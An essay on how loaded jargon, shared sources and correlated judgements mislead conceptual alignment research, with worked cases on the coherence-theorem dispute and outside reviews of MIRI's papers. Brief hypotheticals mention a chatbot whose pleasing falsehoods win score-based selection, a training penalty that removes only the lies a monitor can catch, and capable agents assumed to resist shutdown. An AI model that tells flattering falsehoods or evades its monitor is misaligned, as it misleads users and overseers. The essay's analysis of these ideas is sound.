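There was some disagreement about whether senior researchers share the confusion. One commenter had met it mostly in very junior people, and much less in senior researchers or anyone who had worked extensively with real models. The commenter thought it spreads because junior people recruit others even more junior, and have little time to explain and are strongly tempted to use metaphors. But mesaoptimizer suspected that some senior researchers had also mixed up two meanings long ago, and that everyone who deferred to them then picked up the mistake.

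The reply most relevant to deconfusion came from a commenter who thought practically every term on Turner's list was very poorly understood. In place of "optimal", Turner had proposed a longer phrase for the series of actions that has the highest expected utility, judged by the beliefs we attribute to some entity. The commenter asked whether a utility function is the right way to model an agent, what a belief is, how anyone can tell that a system has one, and why the phrase refers to actions rather than states of the world. Each technical word in the longer phrase needs unpacking too, even though having more of them makes the phrase seem precise. Similarly, a researcher who replaced "agent" with "system trained by reinforcement learning" would have a term that anyone could apply correctly, but would have stopped asking their original question of what makes something an agent.

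*We are confused about agency* objects to the word "confused" because it is partly an in-group signal and suggests that people lack even the concepts to begin talking about agency. The post gives about 65% confidence that this description is incorrect, since statistics, economics, decision theory and several other fields already have extensive literatures on agency. "Deconfusion" has the same connotation. Someone who says they need to deconfuse a subject assumes that its main problem is muddled concepts, when the problem could be missing data or a textbook they haven't read.

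### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

No one in that discussion had experimental evidence about how technical words affect readers. The psychologists Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tested this in nine experiments with 6,698 people, reported in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. Earlier studies seemed to conflict, because some found that people preferred explanations with jargon and others found that people understood them less well.

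The first three experiments differed in how good the explanation was. One topic was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A circular explanation, which only restates what it should explain, was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which leads to discharges of energy that the candy absorbs and gives off again as visible light. Some people read the plain version. Others read a version with jargon added, such as a clause about colliding "charged leptons", or with jargon in place of some of the plain words.

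| Quality of the explanation | Change in satisfaction, jargon added | Change in satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Change in comprehensibility, jargon added | Change in comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

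Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and adding it closed less than half of the gap in satisfaction between them and the complete explanations. When jargon replaced plain words in a circular explanation, people found the explanation more satisfying but said they understood it less.

Cruz and Lombrozo proposed that readers notice the gap in a plain circular explanation but assume that an unfamiliar technical term fills it. To test this, they asked 1,014 people how many gaps an explanation seemed to have. Adding jargon to the circular explanations made people see fewer gaps, and this accounted for part of the increase in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer seem more like an expert, but it did so for complete explanations as well as circular ones, so this effect can't easily explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

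In two further experiments, Cruz and Lombrozo used invented jargon, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". The invented terms still made circular explanations more satisfying, so readers weren't learning anything from the terms. One of the experiments presented the explanations as social media posts to make the setting more realistic.

Two remedies partly worked. One was to have participants answer a follow-up question that required information found only in the complete explanation. The other, tested in a separate experiment with 512 people, was to have participants write their own explanations of what they had read about. Before writing, they rated circular explanations with jargon about 1.1 points more satisfying than those without it, and afterwards the difference was about 0.5 points. Jargon will therefore probably keep some of its appeal even after someone rates and explains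 a concept, as in the procedure for finding gaps.

Reading jargon also made people think that they could explain the subject well themselves. The researchers closely examined explanations by 374 participants, and only 22% of those written after reading jargon contained any. A new group of 421 people then rated the explanations. They preferred the ones that kept the jargon, but saw no reliable difference between the ones that dropped it and the ones by people who had never read any. All the groups underestimated how good their own explanations were, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that people who read jargon would overestimate theirs. An exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than the rest, found that people who had read jargon but failed to reproduce it couldn't tell which of their explanations others would like until they had written them, and then only to some extent.

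The participants were laypeople, so it's unclear how much of this applies to specialists. A chemist who reads "hydrolysis" can describe the reaction, so the word may really fill the gap. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that laypeople aren't necessarily irrational either, since they can reasonably treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something experts know. This works only if somebody does know it. In conceptual alignment research, a reader may assume that the person who coined a term could explain it fully, when that person has only a strong intuition. The experiments didn't test specialists on their own subject, so they can't show how often this happens.

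The experiments are also a better guide to some alignment terms than to others. "Mesa-optimiser" is like the jargon in the experiments, because a newcomer knows at once that they don't know what it means. "Reward" and "agent" are ordinary English words, so a newcomer will feel that they understand them. Jargon lowered people's ratings of comprehensibility, which gives a reader some warning, but a suggestive name probably gives less.

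### When one word has several meanings

Readers may understand an ordinary word differently even when each thinks they understand it. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), the psychologist Louis Marti and colleagues collected people's judgements about how similar things were and what features they had, then used statistical methods to estimate how many distinct concepts lay behind a single word. They estimated at least ten to thirty versions of the concept even for common nouns. People also strongly tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their version.

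Most of these differences do no harm, because two people with slightly different concepts of a penguin will still point to the same bird. Alignment researchers often have no comparable object to point to. Technical fields normally prevent this problem by agreeing on definitions, but in a pre-paradigmatic field people can use a term for years before anyone tries to agree on what it means.

Measurement can sometimes reveal the problem. A commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* wanted to add "human-level knowledge" to Turner's list. Researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves often sort questions by how hard they are for humans. The commenter reported that different measures of this difficulty correlated at only about 0.05 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Either "difficulty" covers several properties, or the datasets don't contain a wide enough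 range of hard and easy questions to tell. Either possibility is a reason to specify the measure when making a claim about difficulty.

"Alignment" has several documented uses besides Rice and Manheim's strict standard of doing exactly what a system's creators want. In *All of Richard_Kennaway's Comments + Replies*, Kennaway gives awkward cases for anyone who thinks of alignment as something to build into a mind from the start. They include a house elf who finds fulfilment in servitude, a pig that wants to be eaten, and the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose makers shape them in the womb to be content with their work. Someone who defines alignment as a match between a system's desires and its makers' has to accept all of these as successes. Someone who refuses probably also requires the arrangement to be good for the elf.

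Other uses of "alignment" differ over which problem the research is meant to solve. In a post about the trouble with the word, the forum user particlemania separates several problems that researchers pursue under that name. A researcher can work on one and barely consider another, for example by aiming for AI systems that keep humans happy but leave them no control over their own lives. Researchers who start from human agency tend to study how people and AI systems interact, and may pay too little attention to systems that develop aims of their own in training.

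In *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, Byrnes found an ambiguity in a narrower phrase, "outer alignment", which roughly means giving an AI system the right objective. Someone had claimed that chatbots' apparent grasp of common-sense morality was evidence of progress on outer alignment. Byrnes replied that this could be spelled out in different ways. In one, the chatbot only judges plans, and a separate system searches for plans that the chatbot will score highly. A chatbot that gives sensible answers to ordinary moral questions might do badly as a judge, because the other system could find strange plans that the chatbot overrates. A reader who pictures the chatbot in conversation could therefore accept the claim, while one who pictures it as a judge could reject it.

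Cruz and Lombrozo define alignment as fitting an AI system's functioning to human goals. They suggest that language models might put jargon into explanations because people like it. They would call this a misalignment, since the explanations people prefer don't necessarily help them learn. But if alignment means giving users what they prefer, the same behaviour counts as aligned.

Two researchers could both call a model "well aligned" and each mean a different one of these ideas. They might never find out, because each would interpret the other's evidence using their own meaning. Asking them whether the house elf counts as aligned would quickly expose one of the differences.

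### Three ways to unpack "optimisation pressure"

"Optimisation pressure" is on Turner's list, and researchers use it for many kinds of search and selection. An invented but typical sentence is "The more optimisation pressure developers apply, the more likely the model is to deceive them." It sounds plausible, perhaps because readers picture pressure in a pipe forcing water out through the leaks. There are at least three ways to check whether anything in it is true.

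#### Banning the word

The simplest is to rewrite the sentence without the term or any close synonym. A commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* who wanted people to do this more often with "optimise" listed some questions that the word hides. What feedback loop raises or lowers the quantity, and what are its steps? In which situations does the loop operate? Does it have the same effect each time round? What else does it change? For the sentence about deception, the answers could describe quite different activities:

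- developers train the model for longer on the same tasks;
- they make each adjustment to the model larger;
- they have the finished model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score;
- they penalise the model whenever a monitor catches it in a lie.

Although the original sentence seemed to make one claim, these activities need separate arguments, and its author would need evidence for four claims. Larger adjustments may just damage the model. Keeping the best of many answers doesn't change the model at all. Penalties for lying might make the model honest, or might remove only the lies that the monitor can detect.

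The phrase "the more likely" is also ambiguous. It could mean that deception becomes steadily more likely, or that it becomes certain at some extreme that nobody will reach. Another commenter raised the same kind of problem with "maximise", which can mean setting something to its highest possible value or just trying to make it bigger.

Banning a term often fails because the writer replaces it with a word such as "selection" or "force", which has the same connotations. It can also produce phrases that are too long to think with. Turner's substitute for "utility" is more than thirty words long. Turner believes the brain can compress such a phrase into a single concept, but another commenter thought verbose terms would use up working memory and make it harder to have new thoughts. If the brain does compress the phrase, the person again has a private term and may eventually forget what it stood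 for.

John Wentworth had a different objection in the same discussion. He thinks people who try to define "optimisation pressure" usually give a definition that doesn't match how they use the term themselves. Their intuitions may still be correct, so a critic who refutes the definition could reject a good idea because its author described it badly.

#### Giving it a neutral name

McDermott's method turns the sentence into "The more G0034 developers apply, the more likely the model is to deceive them." Nobody would believe this without knowing what G0034 is, which shows that the original seemed plausible because of the name. The test takes a few seconds and works on sentences the reader doesn't fully understand.

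In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner recommends a milder version. Reinforcement learning researchers customarily call the systems they train "agents". Turner wants to find out which training methods produce systems that act like agents, and this is harder to ask when every trained system is already called one. The essay recommends "policy", another standard term in the field, as accurate and neutral. The word is neutral only by comparison, since outside the field a policy is a plan that somebody has deliberately adopted.

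A meaningless name removes information along with the connotations. Experts may have good reasons for linking some kinds of optimisation to deception, but a reader of the G0034 version can't recover them. The test also covers only one word at a time, so the sentence still contains "deceive", which implies that the model knows the truth and intends to hide it.

Names that seem neutral can be loaded too. While arguing about whether future AI systems will be "goal-directed optimisers", Turner proposed replacing the phrase with "worldview-421 speculation", in which "speculation" is a loaded word. The other person kept using the original term and gave reasons for expecting such systems, for example that competition might push people to build them. Earlier in the exchange, Turner had separated two claims, agreeing that people will eventually have AI systems that act autonomously to achieve certain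 tasks, but not believing that those systems will have the particular internal structure that classic alignment theory describes. Separating the claims was more useful than the new name because it showed what the two people disagreed about.

A replacement term can bring false connotations of its own, even for readers who are looking for them. In one exchange, someone suggested "converged" as a better word than "optimal" for a model that training no longer changes. Turner disliked it because it seemed to imply that training would inevitably reach the best policy. The other person pointed out that in mathematics a process converges if it gets ever closer to some limit, which needn't be the best or only possible one, and Turner agreed.

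#### Walking through an example

Wentworth recommends asking for a prototypical example and going through the argument with it. He illustrates this with the claim that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world". Asked for an example, its defender might describe a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. As long as the universe contains resources the AI hasn't used for shoes, it could make more by taking them. The example makes it easier for a critic to ask whether anything like current AI systems "wants" shoes in the relevant sense, or whether other considerations would hold the system back.

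For the sentence about deception, suppose a company has a chatbot write several replies to each customer, scores them with a program that predicts customer satisfaction, and sends the highest-scoring one. Suppose also that each reply independently has a 1% chance of containing a pleasing falsehood, and that the program scores such replies above every honest one. The company will send a falsehood whenever at least one reply contains one, and with *n* replies the chance of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

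| Replies written for each customer | Chance that the customer receives a falsehood |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 63% |
| 500 | about 99% |

So the original sentence is partly right, because choosing more strictly by score can greatly increase the share of false replies that customers receive. But the chatbot is the same in every row, so it hasn't become more likely to deceive anyone. Even a false reply may be an honest error that happens to please people, rather than a deception. And the sentence was about the developers, whereas the customers receive the false replies.

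The chatbot example came out badly because we assumed that pleasing falsehoods score highest. Suppose instead that a system writes many attempts at a mathematical proof, and a program accepts only those in which every step is valid. Producing more attempts makes it more likely that one is correct, and selection never favours an invalid proof because the program rejects it. A better sentence would be: "The more strictly a process selects for a score, the more often it will pick errors that the score overrates, if there are any to pick." This version leaves out "pressure" and "deceive", applies to both examples, and could be tested by counting those errors.

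It is also a weaker claim than the original, and an author who meant the original as a claim about training will want to change the example. They might say that when developers reward highly scored answers during training, the model gradually writes more of the pleasing falsehoods. That is a different mechanism and a worse problem, because the model would then produce falsehoods even when nobody was choosing among its answers. The example alone doesn't show whether the model would also intend to deceive.

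Examples can also mislead. A commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* who likes concrete examples had found that telling people to think of them didn't work very well, even after showing them how. Many supposedly concrete examples introduce more suggestive terms, as the shoe-making AI does with "wants". Readers also mistake accidental features of an example for the general point. Someone who saw only the chatbot table might conclude that strict selection is always dangerous. People naturally think first of an example that fits their claim, so it's worth asking for a second one in which the conclusion should fail.

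The physicist Richard Feynman used examples in a way that partly avoids this. As mathematicians told him the conditions of a theorem, he built up an imaginary object that met each one, such as a ball that changed colour or grew hair. When they stated the theorem, he checked it against the ball. He made up the example before he knew the conclusion, so he couldn't choose one to suit it.

Wentworth says that following an argument takes a lot of working memory when he is also tracking what the speaker probably means, what he would mean by the same words, and where the two meanings differ. He can hardly do it when he is tired, and he thinks that asking for an example each time a loaded word comes up would be a good fallback. Asking is harder for readers of an essay, who have to leave a comment and wait for an answer.

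Two colleagues who both accept the sentence about optimisation pressure can get more from the method if each writes down an example before they compare. If one describes months of extra training and the other describes choosing the best of a hundred replies, they have been agreeing to different claims.

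## How much agreement within a research group proves

Two colleagues may compare their examples, find that they mean the same thing, and still both be wrong. Their agreement is evidence for a claim only if at least one of them would probably have objected if the claim were false. In a small field, such an objection is less likely than it seems, because researchers gain confidence from one another's confidence and often don't notice when an explanation hasn't been understood. Many of them also learned the subject from the same few people and essays.

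### Borrowed understanding

In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Sloman and Rabb tested whether people confuse what they know with what others know. Participants in four experiments read descriptions of new natural phenomena, such as a glowing rock, without an explanation. Some read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that scientists did not understand it yet. Both groups had learned equally little about the cause, but people rated their own understanding higher if they believed that scientists understood it.

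The effect was small. The Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too* reports an average rating of just 1.90 for people who believed that scientists had the explanation, so hardly anyone thought they understood the phenomenon well. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when participants read that scientists were keeping their explanation secret. Apparently, other people's understanding adds to our own feeling of understanding only when we think we could get the explanation from them. A researcher whose colleague invented a concept can ask about it at lunch, so an explanation always seems available, even if the researcher never asks and the colleague couldn't give one.

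Rabb, Han and Sloman, in *How others drive our sense of understanding of policies* (2020), ran five more experiments on political issues such as climate change. They proposed combining two common theories, that people hold mistaken opinions because they lack information and that people adopt whatever their group believes. In the combined theory, people's opinions depend on how much they think they know, which depends partly on what others in their community know. People again reported understanding policy proposals better after reading that experts understood them. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the same effect in China, so it isn't peculiar to Americans.

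Relying on experts in this way is usually sensible, since nobody can understand everything they use. It goes wrong when the experts rely on each other in the same way. Suppose Ana thinks Ben can fully explain "goal-directedness", and Ben thinks the same of Ana. Each feels a little clearer about it because of the other, though neither can explain it. The experiments didn't test such a circle, but a group can easily check for one by having everybody write out the explanation alone before reading anyone else's. If every version stops at the same step, the group had no expert on that step.

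### Overestimating what got across

Conversation can fail to expose such gaps because people are poor judges of whether they have been understood. In 1990 the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of a familiar song, chosen from a list of 25, while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners named only about one song in forty. Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, and find it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

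Ordinary speech produces a milder version. In Keysar and Henly's *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), speakers tried to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", which leaves open who has the bicycle. Yudkowsky's *Illusion of Transparency*, which introduced this research to many alignment researchers, gives the figures. Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. They failed to notice 46% of the misunderstandings, and wrongly suspected one in only 12% of the cases where the listener had understood.

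Even after a warning, the speakers still believed that their intonation had made the meaning clear, according to the University of Chicago Chronicle. But people who overheard the exchange and knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker had conveyed it. Knowing the meaning therefore can't be the whole cause of the speakers' overestimation. Keysar suspected an illusion of control, like that of people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they choose the numbers themselves.

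Yudkowsky also describes an experiment with dead idioms. Some participants learned that "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and others that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group thought someone who had never heard the phrase would guess the meaning they had just learned. An alignment researcher who has used "corrigible" or "inner alignment" for years is likely to make the same mistake about newcomers.

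Listeners overrate communication too. Lau and colleagues (2022) had Mandarin speakers address Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers overestimated how much the Americans understood, even after the researchers told them that the Americans didn't know the language, and the Americans thought they had understood far more than they had. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found that Italians overestimated their understanding more with Spanish than with a distant Chinese language, while Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more with the Chinese language. Listeners were more confident with the closer language, which accounted for much of the extra error. An economist reading an alignment paper about agents and utility is a little like an Italian listening to Spanish, because the words are familiar and the economist may notice less often that they mean something else.

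Even trained people can misjudge whether they have been understood when a mistake could do serious harm. For 60% of the patients that hospital interns handed over at the end of a shift, the incoming intern failed to identify what the departing intern thought was the most important point. The interns still rated the handovers as good. People also overestimate how well they have communicated more with close friends than with strangers, presumably because they expect friends to know what they mean. So researchers who have worked together happily for years may check each other's understanding too little, and a colleague's nod is weak evidence that they have understood.

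### Counting judges who make the same mistakes

Even people who understand a claim perfectly can be wrong about it for the same reason, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose ten researchers each score the soundness of an argument from 0 to 100, and each score is the correct one plus an error. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so averaging the scores will cancel much of the error. If half of each researcher's error comes from an essay they have all read, averaging can reduce only the other half.

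Call the variance of one judge's error *v*. Variance is the usual measure of how widely errors spread. If *n* judges are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* independent judges would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

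For ten judges at *r* = 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The formula assumes that all the judges are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that their numerical estimates get equal weight in the average. It is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes. It also leaves out any mistake that every judge is certain to make, which averaging can't reduce. Nobody has measured *r* for a group of alignment researchers, so the 0.5 is only an illustration. A group could roughly estimate its own *r* by listing claims it has abandoned and asking how many members had believed each one. If they were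 usually all wrong together, *r* is high.

By the same arithmetic, an outside reader can be much more valuable than another member. An eleventh member raises the group's effective number from 1.82 to 1.83. An outsider who is just as accurate, and whose errors are independent of the group's, raises it to 2.82 if the group weights the outsider's score properly. Most outsiders will know less than the members, but one whose error variance is twice a member's still adds 0.5, about thirty times what the eleventh member adds. The outsider's typical error would have to be roughly eight times a member's for the outsider to add as little as the eleventh member.

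People don't adjust well for shared sources. In experiments where participants passed beliefs through a network, most drew conclusions without properly allowing for how each report depended on the others. In *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, Oktar and Lombrozo review research on how people respond to ratings, likes and polls, and distinguish between learning from other people's opinions and merely conforming to them. A forum post's high score can reflect both. Some readers will have checked the argument, while others voted for it because it already had a high score, and the total doesn't show how many did which. Agreement among several AI models that learned from similar text raises the same difficulty.

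### A worked case: the coherence theorems

For about fifteen years, many people in AI safety repeated the claim that certain theorems, often called coherence theorems, show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to follow dominated strategies. An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses as though it gave each outcome a number and always picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Since a very capable agent presumably wouldn't follow a dominated strategy, people concluded that it would maximise expected utility, and often inferred from this that it would seek resources and resist being switched off.

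In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts on forums as EJT, looked up the theorems and concluded in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of them supports the claim.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms | It has nothing to do with dominated strategies |
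| Savage's theorem, Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results from other axioms | The same |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into a sure loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | The same, and it doesn't involve dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive |

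Completeness turned out to be the important axiom. It requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can always pick something, but it can do so without either preferring one option or being indifferent, which EJT calls a preferential gap. For example, someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, so their preferences are incomplete and, by the first theorem in the table, they can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

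Defenders of completeness use the money pump argument. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may swap again. It has then lost a dollar for nothing, although it knew in advance which trades it would be offered.

EJT replied that nothing forces the agent to make the second swap. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than something it has already turned down. If it has given up the egg with a dollar, it refuses the egg without one. EJT argued that this policy protects the agent against every money pump for completeness. The agent also never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

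EJT grants in the post that money-pump arguments exist, and that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published one for each of the four axioms in 2022. But EJT objects that these arguments depend on doubtful assumptions about how agents choose, and that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms already assume completeness.

### The replies, and where the dispute stands

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic replied that by the same reasoning someone could write a post called "there are no voting impossibility theorems". Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can satisfy a certain set of reasonable conditions. Real elections may not meet his assumptions, but it would be silly to accuse everyone who mentions the theorem of making a mistake. The critic conceded that the coherence results might not prove much about practice, but said the same was true of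 many theorems. Others thought that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was obviously a coherence theorem and that the title was misleading. EJT replied that the post's definition came from earlier authors, who had used "coherence theorem" for a result about dominated strategies, and that no theorem meets that definition.

This part of the dispute is mostly about a name. The mathematical part moved faster once *Let's look for coherence theorems* stated the disputed claim precisely. The paper agrees that something like the claim had been circulating, though the term may have been unfortunate. It then proves that the precise claim is false in general and looks for variations that might be true.

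johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proved a modest positive result. The setting is a world in which each action has one definite outcome, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Some ways of behaving can't be optimal there for any values the agent might have, unless it values all final states equally. For example, suppose that an agent can move from any room to any other, but always stays where it starts. When it starts in the red room it passes up the blue one, so red must be worth at least as much as blue. When it starts in the blue room, the reverse must hold. The only numbers that fit are equal ones.

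The toy theorem is correct, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with EJT, which is about whether agents' preferences will be complete. The theorem assumes they are, because it describes an agent's values with a single number for each room, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. An agent with a preferential gap between the rooms could also stay where it starts, without valuing them equally.

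Bales, a professional philosopher, also examined the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* and concluded that it fails, though in an instructive way. Readers can't assume this is fully independent support for Thornley (EJT), because Bales thanks Thornley in the paper for feedback. The two philosophers may still have each reached their conclusion alone.

EJT seems to be right on the narrow question. Nobody in these exchanges produced a theorem with the content that people had been citing. It is still open whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and whether that matters much for safety. Someone who still expects such systems to act roughly like maximisers can give other reasons, but has to state them rather than rely on a theorem.

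The history of the claim shows how little repetition can prove. EJT traces it to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which overlooked completeness and so assumed much of what it meant to derive. If most later authors took the claim from that paper or from each other, dozens of statements of it were little better evidence than one. Disagreement didn't expose the problem either. In 2021 Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered Rohin Shah, who had denied that the arguments imply goal-directed AI, but they were debating what would follow from coherence. EJT noted that critics had challenged the argument in many ways, but apparently not by denying that the theorems existed. Anyone could have found the gap in an afternoon by copying out the assumptions of each cited theorem.

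### What outside readers found in MIRI's papers

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI's theoretical research. It asked MIRI for five of its most notable recent results, selected partly to favour newer staff. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and one graduate student) reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then discussed everything for a day.

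They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. They estimated that the reviewed output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

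Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote down how likely he thought outside reviewers were to find each paper bad, middling or good. His forecasts are in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), and the reviewers' verdicts are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

| Subject of the paper | Forecast: bad / middling / good | Outside verdicts |
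|---|---|---|
| Software that can reason about proofs in nearly its own logic | 25% / 65% / 10% | One reviewer, who called it "an important milestone" |
| Probabilities for mathematical statements that respect logical relations | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two reviewers, neither much impressed |
| Learning to predict the results of long computations | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two reviewers, both negative |

Soares expected a lukewarm response to the first paper, but its reviewer liked it. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but a reviewer of the third paper found several gaps in the proof of its main result. The reviewer suspected that MIRI could repair them with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications to fill the gaps. The theorem apparently survived, but an outsider had found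 gaps that the group didn't expect.

Outside readers also made mistakes. The reviewer who found the gaps asked why the paper hadn't used a much simpler standard method. Soares replied that the method fails on an example in the paper, which anyone could verify. The paper's two outside reviewers also contradicted each other. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. They also disagreed about whether earlier researchers had already handled unlimited delays in feedback. A reader could settle that question by searching the literature, but the estimates of difficulty are harder to check.

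MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. But it was more confident than the reviewers that the second and third papers were important, because together they had led to logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet published. Soares agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling alone. Reviewers who looked at one paper at a time could hardly have seen the connection between them.

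MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not the work was good. If so, a reviewer's being unimpressed isn't evidence either way. In comments written before the reviews, Yudkowsky explained that he expected the best ideas to have simple cores, so a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." This is plausible, since good clarifications often sound obvious afterwards, but it could also be used to excuse any amount of poor work. It applies only to judgements of importance, because whether a proof has a gap doesn't depend on how long the reviewer has thought about the subject.

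A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing, with a comparable interest in AI safety, who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now accepted the more limited claim that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

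One enthusiastic review among many doubtful ones is hard to interpret. A funder who consults enough experts will eventually find a supporter for almost any research. But very valuable and unusual research might also get such reviews, if only one reader sees its point. Open Philanthropy at least reported the doubtful opinions along with the favourable one, so readers could weigh them. It also had other reasons for the larger grant, including less worry that people would take it as an endorsement.

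### Insiders who notice failure

Groups sometimes detect their own failures. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports Soares's conclusion that the research directions begun in 2017 had largely failed. Open Philanthropy had reviewed different projects, so his conclusion doesn't show whether its reviewers were right. Because MIRI had kept most of the 2017 work private, few outsiders could have judged it.

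The admission is credible because it hurt MIRI. Some staff left, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. People have less reason to exaggerate their own failures than their successes. A year earlier, MIRI had felt that it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results, which proved the better guide. Soares said that he and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very advanced AI might arrive. They were comparing the work with a deadline, which doesn't depend on how promising an idea feels.

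Insiders are less well placed to explain a failure. Soares didn't know whether the work had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was hard or because the underlying theory was wrong, and he and others still had some hope for the theory. Someone who had never believed in the theory might have found it easier to consider that it was wrong.

### When only specialists can judge

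A researcher could object that outsiders don't know enough to judge the work. The reviewer of the paper on proofs estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers said they weren't well qualified to judge that paper's technical merit. Soares added that researchers choose which problems to pursue partly by mathematical intuition, which is very hard to pass on. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding.

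That is possible, but people who find a subject promising are also the ones who keep thinking about it. The most experienced people would then be optimistic even if the subject led nowhere, much as most people who have studied astrology for twenty years believe in it. Christiano's case is more complicated, because one of the advisers, who shared his doubts about how much MIRI's problem mattered, still called the paper on proofs a meaningful step forward. The opinion of someone who can judge progress on a problem separately from its importance is better evidence than the opinion of someone who likes or dislikes the whole programme.

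The objection is strongest for questions such as which problem to work on next, where an outsider may have little to offer, and much weaker for particular steps in an argument. A logician can check what a theorem assumes without any view about AI, and a statistician can check a proof about prediction. EJT needed to know decision theory to examine the coherence claim, but not to share the alignment community's intuitions about advanced agents. An author can therefore divide a conceptual argument into parts and find competent outsiders to check most of them, even if only 20 people could judge the whole.

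### Choosing an outside reader

The best reader is usually a specialist in the field the argument draws on. For a claim about agents and utility, that might be a decision theorist who learned the subject from textbooks rather than alignment forums. The reader should have nothing to gain from the idea's success and should preferably not be a close friend, since authors assume friends already know what they mean. It also helps if the reader would enjoy finding a mistake. If the argument draws on two fields, it is easier to find a specialist in each than one person who knows both.

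"Do you agree?" is a poor question. A polite reader will say yes, and a reader from a neighbouring field may say it in good faith after misunderstanding half the words. It is better to ask for work that would come out differently if the reader hadn't understood, or if the argument were wrong:

1. Restate the claim in writing, without the author's terms and before any conversation with the author.
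2. Choose the cited result that the argument depends on most, look it up, and list its assumptions.
3. Name the weakest step and describe what would make it false.
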